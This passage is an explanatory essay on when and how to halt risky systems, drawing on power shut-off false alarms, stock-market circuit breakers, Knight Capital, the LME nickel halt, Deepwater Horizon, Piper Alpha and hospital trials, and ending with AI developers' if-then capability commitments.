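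Simmons and Sutter acknowledge that earlier research had found little evidence of a false-alarm effect. Residents respond less to warnings in counties with more false alarms, but surveys show that a county's actual rate does not predict how high its residents think the rate is. This complicates the usual explanation, that people lose trust after hearing too many false warnings. People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Either experiencing false alarms affects behaviour without changing what people say they believe, or those counties differ in some other way that the statistics did not capture.

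Power shut-offs produce false alarms too. Southern California Edison warns customers if there is at least a 25% chance that their circuit will meet the shut-off criteria. In January 2025 it warned 712,769 customers, and 382,720 of them, or 54%, kept their power. About 33,000 others lost power without warning. The company points out in its action plan that a higher threshold would mean fewer unnecessary notices but more missed ones (Southern California Edison, 2026).

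Customers who tire of shut-off notices and ignore them still lose their power, but pressure on the people who set the thresholds can prevent a shut-off. In September 2021, three months after the CPUC found that Edison had broken the shut-off guidelines, the company raised its fire-index threshold from 12 to 13 for most areas. Edison attributed the change to an analysis of past fires, and the timing may be a coincidence. LAist reported that Edison made its settings more sensitive again for 2025 and expected more shut-offs. In October 2025, the CPUC's president wrote to Edison with concerns about the scope and length of its shut-offs and how it had handled the new thresholds.

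The action plan's main response is to make the lines safer through work such as insulating the wires, which allows higher wind thresholds. Edison reviewed 22 circuits that had lost power repeatedly in 2025 and estimated how much less often the wind would exceed their thresholds after this work. For 18 of them, the estimated reduction was at least half. Insulating a wire before raising its threshold can reduce false halts without leaving a more dangerous line switched on, whereas raising the threshold just because customers are tired of shut-offs leads to fewer false halts but more missed ones.

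## Choosing between an automatic halt and one called by a person

Southern California Edison had thresholds for cutting the power, but a person still had to order each shut-off. On US stock exchanges, computers stop trading across the whole market if share prices fall far enough in a day, so the halt doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to order it. Other trading systems run until someone decides to stop them. Finance therefore has examples of both approaches, including an automatic rule that regulators dropped after four trading days and a firm that lost $460 million while its staff looked for a fault.

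### The US circuit breaker

A *market-wide circuit breaker* is a rule that halts trading in every stock at once when prices move by a set amount. The US version compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with its value at the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
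| 20% | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day. A data processor receives a new value of the index every second. When the index crosses a level that triggers a halt, the processor alerts the exchanges, which stop trading in more than 9,000 securities. Connault (2020) of the exchange IEX explains that traders can still submit and cancel orders during the halt, but nobody can buy or sell a stock until an auction reopens it.

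The rule goes back to 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 companies, fell 22.6%. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by US exchanges and advisers from large trading firms, recounts what followed. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded that chaos and system failures had in effect halted the market anyway, and that planning coordinated halts in advance was far better. In 1988 the exchanges agreed to stop trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points (then 12%) and for two hours if it fell 400 points (then 19%).

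Points were a poor unit for the triggers because the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall as share prices rose. By January 1997, the old 250-point trigger had shrunk to about 4% without anyone deciding to tighten it. The exchanges raised the triggers that month to 350 and 550 points, and a 350-point fall was still only 5.4%.

The new triggers did not last long either. On 27 October 1997, a 350-point fall in the Dow, by then a drop of just 4.54%, stopped trading for half an hour. After trading resumed, the index dropped another 200 points in 24 minutes, setting off the second halt and closing the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, noted that the Dow had fallen by as much on 11 earlier days since 1945, and saw little evidence that the market had been running out of buyers. The general view afterwards was that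 the triggers were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling.

In 1998 the exchanges switched to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. On 6 May 2010, in the Flash Crash, the Dow lost about 9% and rebounded within minutes. Trading continued because the fall never reached 10%, and this time most people thought a halt would have been better. Having raised the thresholds after a halt that seemed unnecessary, the exchanges lowered them to their present levels in 2012 because a necessary halt seemed to have been missed. They had few events to learn from and no obvious alternative.

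### The four halts of March 2020

The 7% trigger came into use four times in ten days as Covid-19 spread. The market opens at 9:30 a.m.

| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point after the halt | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The stock exchanges halted all four times. CME, an exchange for futures (contracts to buy or sell later at a price fixed now), does not receive the automatic alert. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and manually stopped trading about a minute later, after some 4,400 contracts had traded. Relying on people caused this delay even though they only had to relay a decision.

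The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market. It found that second-to-second movement in quoted prices was unusually high on the four days but subsided soon after trading resumed. For ordinary shares, the movement settled at about the level of other turbulent days that spring.

The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, reached a similar view in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Its researchers used detailed trade and quote records to compare conditions before and after the halts for stocks just inside and just outside the S&P 500. On average, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. The two groups of stocks responded in much the same way.

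Both studies come from the industry that runs the halts, and both rely on before-and-after comparisons. A halt begins during a steep fall, so conditions might well improve afterwards even without it. Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, tried to allow for this with *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. They found that volatility rose immediately after markets reopened. The *spread*, the gap between the best prices for buying and selling, also widened, which made trading more expensive. But trading volume rose too, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. Li and Yao conclude that the halts helped to stabilise the market despite making conditions worse at first. However, their method depends on having a good comparison group, and the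 halts covered every US stock at once.

Halts in single stocks are easier to study because other stocks keep trading. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) found that pauses on the NASDAQ exchange helped prices reflect new information but increased volatility and widened spreads. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) examined halts among 10,000 shares and other instruments in the European Union during 2016, and found lower volatility afterwards but wider spreads. The evidence that halts temporarily raise trading costs is therefore more consistent than the evidence that they reduce volatility.

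Halts may be useful even if they don't calm anyone. Kodres, in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, points out that a pause lets overloaded systems catch up and gives the clearing house, which guarantees trades, time to check whether its members can pay. But Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market as the index approached the trigger in March 2020, and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts. If Chen is right, all four were false halts, but together they stopped trading for only an hour.

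### The magnet effect

A published threshold lets people act before the halt. Suppose trading stops when an index falls 7%. The index is already down 6.5%, and an investor plans to sell 1,000 shares over the afternoon. Since trading may soon stop, selling all 1,000 now seems safer. If enough investors do the same, the rule meant to prevent a panic causes the fall to reach 7%, which is called the *magnet effect*.

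*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how an approaching trading halt could push prices down. Anyone who still holds shares when the market stops has to keep them, whatever the news. As a halt gets closer, fewer people want to hold shares, so the price has to drop further to attract buyers. The paper also examines trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market moved towards a trigger, prices became more volatile, trading increased and sharp falls became more likely. But investors who have just seen a fall of 5% usually have other reasons to be nervous, and they might have behaved similarly without a circuit breaker.

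Researchers disagree about whether the magnet effect occurred in March 2020. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group argued that the index showed no particular tendency to move toward the triggers. The index kept falling after each halt at 7%, and on 16 March it fell as low as −12.2% without reaching the 13% trigger. Kodres examined the same days and found that prices fell faster as they neared the threshold, as the magnet effect predicts.

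Three of the four halts are poor tests, because most of the bad news had arrived overnight. On 16 March the index crossed 7% one second after the opening, which left no time for a rush. Connault found that on 9 March a fund that tracks the index was already down 7% about twenty minutes before the market opened. The official index took until 9:34 to catch up because it used the previous day's closing price for any stock that had not yet traded. Investors could watch the trigger approach only on 18 March, when prices slid for two hours, and one day is very little evidence.

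### China's four days with a circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, the main index of Chinese shares, moved 5% in either direction, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. and 7% at 1:33 p.m., less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it was down 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58 a.m., so investors could trade for only about 13 minutes that day. Regulators suspended the rule from 8 January, after the market had lost more than a tenth of its value.

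Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, studied Chinese index futures minute by minute, looking for *jumps*, price moves too sudden to be part of ordinary volatility. They found 13 jumps in 2,700 minutes in the ten trading days before the circuit breaker rule, and 10 in 624 minutes under it, more than three times the rate. Jumps were more likely when the index was closer to the level that triggered a halt. In a period without the rule, when the index also fell far enough to have triggered a halt, closeness to that level made no significant difference.

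That comparison makes this better evidence for a magnet effect than the American futures data, because it helps to separate the effect of the rule from that of the fall itself. The evidence is still thin, since there were only ten jumps, and neither ordinary volatility nor the chance of a further price fall rose near the trigger. Jian and colleagues also left out everything after the first halt on each day, so they did not test the most dramatic part of the collapse, the drop from 5% to 7%.

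The spacing of the levels probably best explains why China's experience was so much worse. When trading resumed after the first halt, Chinese investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would close the market until the next day. In the US, 13 percentage points separate the first halt from the one that ends the day. The American rule of 1997 had the same flaw as the Chinese one. Its second trigger was close to the first and closed the market early, and prices fell from one to the other in under half an hour.

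China's triggers were also tight for such a volatile market. The CSI 300 had lost 45% in three months in 2015, whereas the S&P 500 had fallen 7% within a day only 16 times since 1962, including the four days in March 2020. Chen told Vereckey that more volatile markets need wider thresholds. The investors differed too. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) report that individuals dominate trading in China, and that the halts made the market take longer to settle on a price and contributed to speculation. Nobody in China had experienced such a halt before, while American traders had known about theirs for 32 years. We can't tell from two bad days how much each of these factors mattered.

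### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, had no rule for stopping its order router, the system that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes the result.

In July 2012 Knight installed new software on the router, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. The old code on that server had once counted the shares it traded so that it could stop when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counting function elsewhere in 2005 and had not retested the code. When the market opened on 1 August, the server sent orders without stopping. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes and left Knight with about $6.65 billion in unintended stock positions. Knight lost more than $460 million, about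 $10 million a minute.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a very large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. At the average pace of that morning, the account would have passed its limit in about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

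Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then developed the same fault as the eighth.

The staff at Knight seem to have treated the problem as something to diagnose, and nothing in the order suggests that anyone was attached to the router or wanted to keep it running for profit. The account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell what was wrong, and they had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A trigger criterion would have helped because it requires no diagnosis. They could have disconnected the router once the account passed $2 million and looked for the cause afterwards.

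A written rule for staff to follow would probably have saved most of the money Knight lost. If losses grew evenly, Knight would have lost about $20 million with a supervisor who took two minutes to halt trading, and less than $1 million with an automatic cut-off that worked within a few seconds. Knight knew how to build such a cut-off, since some strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down automatically when they exceeded their limits. It agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that block orders beyond preset limits.

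### The nickel market in March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) halted nickel trading only after the price had almost quadrupled. Its consultants, Oliver Wyman, reconstructed the events in an independent review published with the *LME Group Response to Oliver Wyman Independent Review* (2023).

Several large producers and traders held *short positions* in nickel, which lose money when the price rises. After Russia invaded Ukraine, metal prices rose, and holders of short positions had to put up more cash as security. Some bought nickel to close their positions, which pushed the price higher and led to more demands for cash. The price rose from $27,080 to $101,365 a tonne over three trading days.

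The exchange had automatic price bands, which restrict how far a trade can differ from a reference price, but they did not stop the rise. It introduced a limit on how far the price could move in a day only after the crisis. On Monday 7 March nickel rose 69%, nearly five times its next largest daily move in 20 years. Trading resumed at 1 a.m. on Tuesday, and the price surged from about 5:30 a.m. It passed $100,000 and fell back to about $80,000 before the exchange suspended trading at 8:15 a.m.

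By then a halt alone was not enough. The exchange also cancelled every nickel trade made that day and kept the market shut for a week, according to Desai (2022) in *LME appoints consultancy to review chaotic nickel suspension*. The cancelled trades were worth $3.9 billion, according to City AM's *Long-awaited report delivers damning verdict on LME nickel chaos*. The exchange had cancelled trades in one of its contracts only once before in its 145 years, notes Bray in *HKEX’s London Metal Exchange names Oliver Wyman to review nickel trading chaos*. Investors sued, but the High Court in London rejected their challenge in 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed an appeal in 2024. In 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, nevertheless fined the exchange £9.2 million for inadequate systems and controls.

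Oliver Wyman did not examine how the exchange made its decisions, so the review cannot show whether anyone hesitated. The signal was ambiguous at first, because a war involving a major nickel producer is a good reason for the price to rise. It was much less ambiguous by Monday evening, when nickel was up 69% and zinc and aluminium had hardly moved. A rule to stop trading after a rise twice as large as any in the previous 20 years would have halted the market that day, before any of the trades the exchange later cancelled. Such a rule is easy to propose in hindsight, but someone could have calculated the threshold beforehand from public prices.

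### Where the reluctance goes

An automatic halt removes reluctance at the moment of decision. The US exchanges stopped trading every time the index reached the trigger in March 2020, while airline crews break off only about 3% of the landings they should break off. But people can still be reluctant when they set the threshold, and they can abolish a rule whose halts they dislike. In China, nobody blocked the automatic halts on 4 and 7 January 2016, but the rule was no longer in force by the 8th.

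Arguing about thresholds in advance is better than arguing during a crisis, because people have time and data, but those who lose money when the system stops can still apply pressure. In March 2020, S&P 500 futures could not fall more than 5% in overnight trading. The trading firm Optiver complains in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that such limits kept firms from managing their risks and that overnight volumes dropped by nearly 90%. CME widened the limit to 7% that October, after a task force that included industry representatives recommended it. The change may have been sensible, since it matched the limit for stocks, but exchanges have a commercial interest in pleasing their customers.

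An exchange can also accept automatic halts more easily than most operators, because a halt harms it less than it harms a trading firm. During a 15-minute halt, the exchange mostly waits for its fees, while investors bear the risk of being unable to sell. The LME had more at stake than a typical stock exchange, because its sister company clears the trades and would have had to deal with members that failed to pay. Knight, as a trading firm, would have had to interrupt its own business. The good record of the US circuit breaker is therefore evidence about halts that an outsider imposes and nobody can refuse. A firm that installs an automatic halt on its own system can also loosen it, unless someone outside the firm, such as a regulator, controls the setting.

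Automation also needs a signal that a machine can measure in time and that tracks the danger. The S&P 500 is updated every second, and even that was four minutes late on 9 March. A large fall in prices may mean that the market has broken down, or only that the news is terrible. Chen would like regulators to look for more direct signs of disorderly trading, but those are harder to reduce to one figure. If a courier smells burning but the temperature light stays off, only a person can stop the van. An automatic trigger should therefore leave people free to halt earlier, as Edison's thresholds did.

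Exact triggers have a further disadvantage when people can influence the signal. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found mixed evidence for the effect, but it describes a theoretical reason why rule-based halts encourage traders to hurry. Traders can see exactly when such a halt will come, which is harder when a person makes the decision. This matters less for power shut-offs, because publishing the threshold doesn't affect the wind. It could matter in a factory that stops its production line after the tenth defect. After the ninth, staff might rush an order through or stop recording defects.

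Short automatic halts avoid some of these problems. During the Flash Crash, CME's computers paused trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds at about 2:45 p.m., after a rapid fall of 5%. The Dow had been dropping since 2:32 and began to rebound at about the time of the pause. The pause may not have caused the recovery, but five seconds of lost trading cost very little, so by the break-even rule such a halt is worthwhile even if the danger is improbable. A brief automatic halt can therefore have a low trigger, and people can use the time to decide whether a longer one is necessary. China's rule did not let people make that decision, because its most expensive halt was also automatic and came only two percentage points after the first.

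## Giving people the authority to stop and rehearsing its use

No automatic trigger covers every danger, so somebody also needs *halt authority*, the recognised power to stop the system without asking permission. Many industrial companies give it to all their workers and call it *stop-work authority*. It is easy to grant, but people may never use it. In two of the worst accidents in offshore oil production, work continued while people who might have stopped it explained away a warning or waited for instructions.

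### The pressure test on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was preparing to temporarily leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Heavy drilling mud was helping to hold back the oil and gas. The crew planned to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater, so the cement at the bottom of the well would have to hold.

Only a *negative pressure test* could check that cement. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well below the pressure outside, closes the well and watches the pressure. It stays constant if the cement is sound. If it rises, or fluid keeps flowing from an open pipe, something is leaking in.

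The presidential commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill reconstructed the test in its Chief Counsel's Report (2011). The crew could measure pressure in the drill pipe and in the kill line, a separate pipe into the same well. The pressures below are in pounds per square inch (psi).

| Approximate time | What the crew did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 4:58 p.m. | Released pressure from the drill pipe but could not get below 260 | Drill pipe rose to 1,262 |
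| 5:26 p.m. | Released it again, down to 0 | Drill pipe rose to 773 |
| 5:53 p.m. | Released it through the kill line, down to 0 | Drill pipe rose to 1,400 |
| From 6:40 p.m. | Released pressure from the kill line and later watched it for 30 minutes | Kill line stayed at 0, drill pipe at 1,400 |

The two pipes should have shown the same pressure. All parties now agree that the 1,400 psi came from oil and gas leaking past the failed cement.

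According to the BP staff who were there, Jason Anderson, a supervisor for the rig's owner, Transocean, attributed the reading to a "bladder effect". Heavy mud above the well was supposedly pressing on a rubber seal, which passed the pressure on to the fluid below. Anderson said this happened all the time, and the driller had apparently seen it too. The Commission's investigators found no evidence for the theory, and every industry expert they spoke to said no such effect exists. Even if it did, releasing the pressure would have removed it.

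BP's two representatives on the rig, Bob Kaluza and Don Vidrine, were changing shifts. Vidrine insisted on the kill-line test and talked about the 1,400 psi reading for so long that the crew found it funny. But once the kill line stayed at zero, he accepted that the well was sound. Kaluza later told BP's investigators that the bladder effect had to be real if Anderson had seen it so often. Anderson and the driller were among the 11 people killed in the explosion that night, and Transocean disputes the BP accounts, so it remains uncertain who persuaded whom.

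The crew could stop work over a safety concern, and industry practice gave BP's representative the final say on whether the test had passed, so a lack of authority does not explain what happened. The investigators believe that everyone involved decided as a group, and that the group's wish for agreement probably obscured who was responsible. If everyone may call a halt, each person can easily take the others' silence to mean that no halt is needed.

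### What a written criterion could have changed

The crew had almost nothing in writing to judge the test by. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for it, and the US regulator did not require the test. BP's instructions specified when to run it, but not what pressures to expect, what counted as a pass or what to do after a failure. "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails", Kaluza admitted. Nobody had calculated how much fluid should come out. When the crew released the pressure for the second time, about 15 barrels flowed out, but a calculation would have predicted three to five.

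The National Commission says the readings were unambiguous. The people on the rig seem to have found them ambiguous because they believed a false explanation that made the readings seem harmless. Better training might have corrected that belief, but a written criterion could have worked even if they still held it. Suppose BP had written that the test fails, and the mud stays in the well, if the pressure in either pipe rises after the crew has released it. The readings would have met that criterion three times before the crew turned to the kill line. Anderson would have needed to argue for breaking a rule, which is harder than offering an explanation to puzzled colleagues.

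The crew might still have gone ahead. It had already departed from one written instruction by starting the test on the drill pipe instead of the kill line, and airline crews usually land even when much clearer criteria require them to abandon the landing.

A carelessly written criterion could even have made things worse. Kaluza and Vidrine both described success in terms of whether fluid flowed, and BP had told the regulator that it would run the test on the kill line. Under a rule based on those ideas, the well might have passed if the kill line showed no flow for 30 minutes, and it showed none. The line may have been blocked by a closed valve, or by a thick fluid that BP had pumped into the well partly to avoid paying to dispose of it as hazardous waste. When one gauge on a well gives an alarming reading and another gives a reassuring one, the rule should keep the mud in place until somebody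 has explained the difference and checked the explanation.

Nobody on the rig appears to have phoned BP's engineers on shore for advice about the test, although BP staff on the rig had phoned them the day before about another problem. No company rule required a call. Shortly before 9 p.m., with the mud already coming out, Vidrine told an engineer in Houston that the crew had had problems with the test but had resolved them. The engineer could see the recorded pressures on a screen but apparently didn't pursue the matter. He heard about the problem only after the crew had explained it away, and an earlier call might have produced a different answer.

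### Stopping the pumps but not closing the well

The crew had another chance to prevent the blowout. At 9:01 p.m. the drill-pipe pressure began to rise when it should have been falling. Between 9:08 and 9:14 it rose by about 250 psi with the main pumps off, and nobody seems to have noticed.

At 9:30 the crew called a partial halt, shutting down the pumps to investigate why the drill pipe and the kill line were showing different pressures. Over the next five minutes the drill-pipe pressure climbed by about 550 psi. The crew opened a valve to release some of the pressure, but it shot up again when they closed the valve. Anderson and the driller were concerned but calm, and Anderson expected to need a little longer to work out the cause.

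The crew apparently never made a *flow check*, which means looking to see whether fluid is still coming out of the well with the pumps off, and which would have shown them that the well was flowing. Anderson began closing the well at 9:41, about when mud was shooting up the derrick. The investigators concluded that the crew could have prevented the blowout by recognising the earlier signs and closing the well before oil and gas reached the pipe leading up to the rig.

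The crew tried to explain the anomaly while the danger grew, as the staff at Knight Capital had. Unlike Knight's staff, they had already stopped part of the operation, the pumps, but the oil and gas kept rising. People with the authority to halt a system need to know which action makes it safe, and they should take that action before looking for the cause.

### The platforms that kept pumping to Piper Alpha

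At about 10 p.m. on 6 July 1988, an explosion shook Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by Occidental. The fires that followed destroyed the platform, and 167 people died. A control room operator pressed the emergency stop straight after the explosion, but a valve on the pipe that carried oil to shore apparently did not close tightly.

Two other platforms, Texaco's Tartan and Occidental's Claymore, sent oil into the same pipeline. As long as they kept pumping, their oil could flow backwards through the leaking valve into the fire. According to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha*, Tartan began to shut down its oil production at about 10:40 and Claymore at about 11:00.

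Macleod and Richardson think that stopping the oil sooner would probably have made a difference, because burning oil was heating the gas pipelines beneath the platform, but it is hard to say how much. Emptying the gas pipelines would almost certainly have taken too long to help. Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy*, more cautiously says that the backward flow of oil may have contributed to the fire. The first gas pipeline burst at 10:20, and Macleod and Richardson think Piper could not have been saved after that. A halt would therefore have had to take effect within 20 minutes to save the platform, and the managers of Tartan and Claymore seem to have learned of the fire only towards the end of that time.

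Even then they kept pumping. Macleod and Richardson attribute the delay to the loss of communications with Piper. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* attributes it to the crews not feeling empowered to stop production without an instruction from shore, even though they could see the platform burning. Both explanations may be right, because a crew that waits for an instruction to stop will keep producing if communications fail. A default to halt would have avoided this, for example a rule that a platform must stop pumping if a connected platform is on fire and nobody there can be reached.

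Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the managers on Claymore and Tartan were ill prepared for an emergency on Piper (Vielvoye, 1990). Occidental had safety policies and procedures for Piper itself, but its practice was deficient, and it had not ensured that people received the intended emergency training. Macleod and Richardson report that newcomers who had worked offshore before might get little more than a booklet and an instruction to read it. The energy secretary told Parliament that, in Cullen's view, neither workers nor managers on the platform had adequate training or preparation for a major emergency (Hansard, 1990).

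Cullen made 106 recommendations. He said every operator should have a regularly reviewed procedure for shutting down production if a connected platform has an emergency. He also recommended better command systems, emergency training and drills. These were sensible responses to what had gone wrong, but an accident inquiry cannot show which of them would have made the managers stop sooner.

### What emergency exercises rehearse

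The case for rehearsal is strongest where people cannot learn what to do from experience. Larken (1995), in *Practical Emergency Management*, points out that plant managers may face a major emergency once or twice in their careers, or never. Fire commanders can rely on intuition because they have seen many fires, but a plant manager who seizes on the first plausible idea may well be wrong. Larken cites Cullen's view that the manager of an offshore installation needs an ability to command that ordinary management jobs do not require.

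Companies did not usually look for that ability when they chose their managers. In *Selecting Managers for a Hazardous Environment*, Slaven and Flin (1994) found that companies relied mainly on past performance, appraisals and recommendations. A manager who keeps production high in ordinary weeks may not be the one most willing to stop it. The industry had begun to use more emergency simulations because of concern about competence, and Slaven and Flin suggest that careful assessments from these could also help in choosing managers.

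Larken, a former rear admiral, ran a company that trained such managers and had watched many of them in simulated emergencies. Some denied that there was a problem or busied themselves with trivia. Others settled for whatever answer somebody offered them, which is close to what BP's representatives did with the bladder effect 15 years later. Exercises can therefore bring out a kind of mistake that people make in real operations. Larken believes that good exercises help enormously, but he sold them for a living and gives no figures on whether trained managers did better in real emergencies.

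Larken's main example also leaves out the decision to halt. It opens with a gas leak, an explosion and a fire, and automatic systems handle much of the shutdown. The manager then has to decide how to fight the fire, whether to risk lives to reach trapped workers and when to evacuate. Someone could become very good at these decisions and still be slow to stop a plant that is running normally apart from one strange reading. An exercise based on Deepwater Horizon would begin with a strange reading and a respected colleague who has an explanation for it.

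### A trial of emergency calls in hospitals

Hospitals have tested a package of written criteria, authority and training more rigorously than the oil industry has. A patient's breathing, pulse or blood pressure often worsens for hours before the heart stops. Many hospitals therefore have a *medical emergency team*, a group of intensive-care specialists whom any nurse or doctor can call to a ward if a patient meets a written criterion, such as a very low blood pressure. Staff can also call the team if they are seriously worried about a patient whose measurements do not meet any of the criteria.

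In the MERIT trial, published in 2005, Hillman and colleagues randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce such a team or to carry on as before. The 12 hospitals that introduced one first trained their staff for four months, and the researchers then compared the two groups for six months.

| Per 1,000 admissions | New system | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 8.7 | 3.1 |
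| Cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths or unplanned transfers to intensive care | 5.31 | 5.86 |

Staff made almost three times as many calls under the new system, which is good evidence that the package changed what they did. The difference in outcomes was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.64).

One reason may be that staff often didn't call when they should have. Staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later had an unplanned transfer to intensive care. This figure leaves out patients who met a criterion and then recovered, including any whom a call saved from intensive care, so the overall compliance rate may be different.

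Even useful calls would make little difference at that rate. Suppose every patient heading for one of the bad outcomes first meets a criterion, staff call for 30% of them, and one call in three prevents the outcome. The new system would then prevent 10% of bad outcomes, reducing them from 5.86 to about 5.3 per 1,000 admissions. The hospitals with the new system had a rate very close to this, but the match proves nothing because the assumptions are invented. A trial of 23 hospitals could easily miss a reduction of that size.

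Some calls may also have come too late, or been for patients the team could not help. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell over time across the two groups of hospitals combined, so usual practice may have been improving too, which would have narrowed the gap. Or the teams may not have helped much. The trial's results don't show which explanation is right, so they support written criteria as a way to get more calls but not as a proven way to save lives.

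### Checklists in simulated operations

Arriaga and colleagues (2013) tested written checklists for people who already knew they were in a crisis. They took 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest during surgery. Each team handled half of its emergencies with the checklists and half from memory. Teams missed 6% of the essential steps with the checklists and 23% without them, and every team did better with the checklists.

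The effect is large, and differences in skill between teams can't easily explain it because the researchers compared each team with itself. It suggests that a written procedure can help trained people act correctly under pressure, so whoever calls a halt should probably have the shutdown steps in writing rather than rely on memory. But the patients were mannequins, and the researchers measured missed steps, not survival. The teams also had no reason to hesitate, because they wouldn't lose money by treating a simulated cardiac arrest.

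### What rehearsal adds to a written rule

Neither hospital trial shows what rehearsal contributes by itself. MERIT introduced the criteria, the training and the team together, so the extra calls could have come from any of them. Arriaga and colleagues put all their teams through simulations and varied only whether they had checklists, so their trial isolates the effect of the checklists but not of practice.

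Fransen and colleagues (2017) came closer to isolating the effect of rehearsal in a Dutch trial that randomly assigned 24 maternity units either to a day of team training in simulated emergencies or to no such training. Over the following year, the two groups had similar overall rates of serious complications. Injuries to babies whose shoulders had become stuck during birth were about half as common in the trained units. Practice may have improved how staff handled that emergency, but the trial made many separate comparisons, and one favourable result could easily arise by chance. The trial did not test whether practice makes people more willing to stop a profitable activity.

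Rehearsal may not make people more willing to stop. Airline pilots train for go-arounds and feel confident of flying them well, but still land from most unstable approaches. Practising a manoeuvre teaches people how to perform it, but may do little to help them decide to start it unless the exercise includes the doubts they would have in a real case and colleagues who want to continue.

Calling a medical emergency team is like ordering a halt in that a nurse has to act on an uncertain sign, may have to bypass the patient's doctor, and risks looking foolish if nothing is wrong. But the call brings extra help and doesn't stop anything that earns money. If the patient turns out to be well, the hospital has lost a few minutes of the specialists' time, whereas a false halt on an oil platform loses production. Staff who often fail to make a call with so little to lose would probably be even slower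 to order an expensive halt. The checklist trial is less similar to a halt, because its teams did not have to decide whether the danger was real.

In a direct test, researchers would give every operator the same written criterion and the same authority to stop, but have only half of them practise using both. Some weeks later, they would send all the operators ambiguous signals during a realistic shift, with a bonus for output and a senior colleague who offers a harmless explanation. Some of the signals should be false alarms, to show whether rehearsal helps people recognise real problems or only makes them stop more often. The researchers should also record how long people take to stop, since the managers on Tartan and Claymore did eventually shut down.

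## How AI companies' written triggers have fared

AI developers have to write stopping criteria for models that don't exist yet and for catastrophes that no model has caused, whereas oil companies and hospitals write theirs for dangers that have already killed people. Since 2023, several AI developers have published rules on which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release, or even to keep developing, without stronger protection. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had such a rule the longest. It brought in stricter safeguards in 2025 before it knew whether it needed them, and in 2026 it withdrew its pledge to pause.

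### The if-then commitment

An *if-then commitment* is an AI developer's promise that if a model reaches a specified capability, the developer will delay work until specified safeguards are in place. The "if" is a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which the promise takes effect. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

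Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The model would cross the threshold if it gave a novice, who might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10%. The developer could then offer the model only in ways that reliably kept this advice from determined users. It would also have to protect the *model weights*, the numbers that make up the model, because a thief who had them could undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that couldn't do both should not release the model or even store it. In practice, that probably means pausing development once tests show that the model is close to the threshold.

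A developer can avoid this halt by having the safeguards ready in time, so it might keep its promise for years without ever showing that it is willing to halt.

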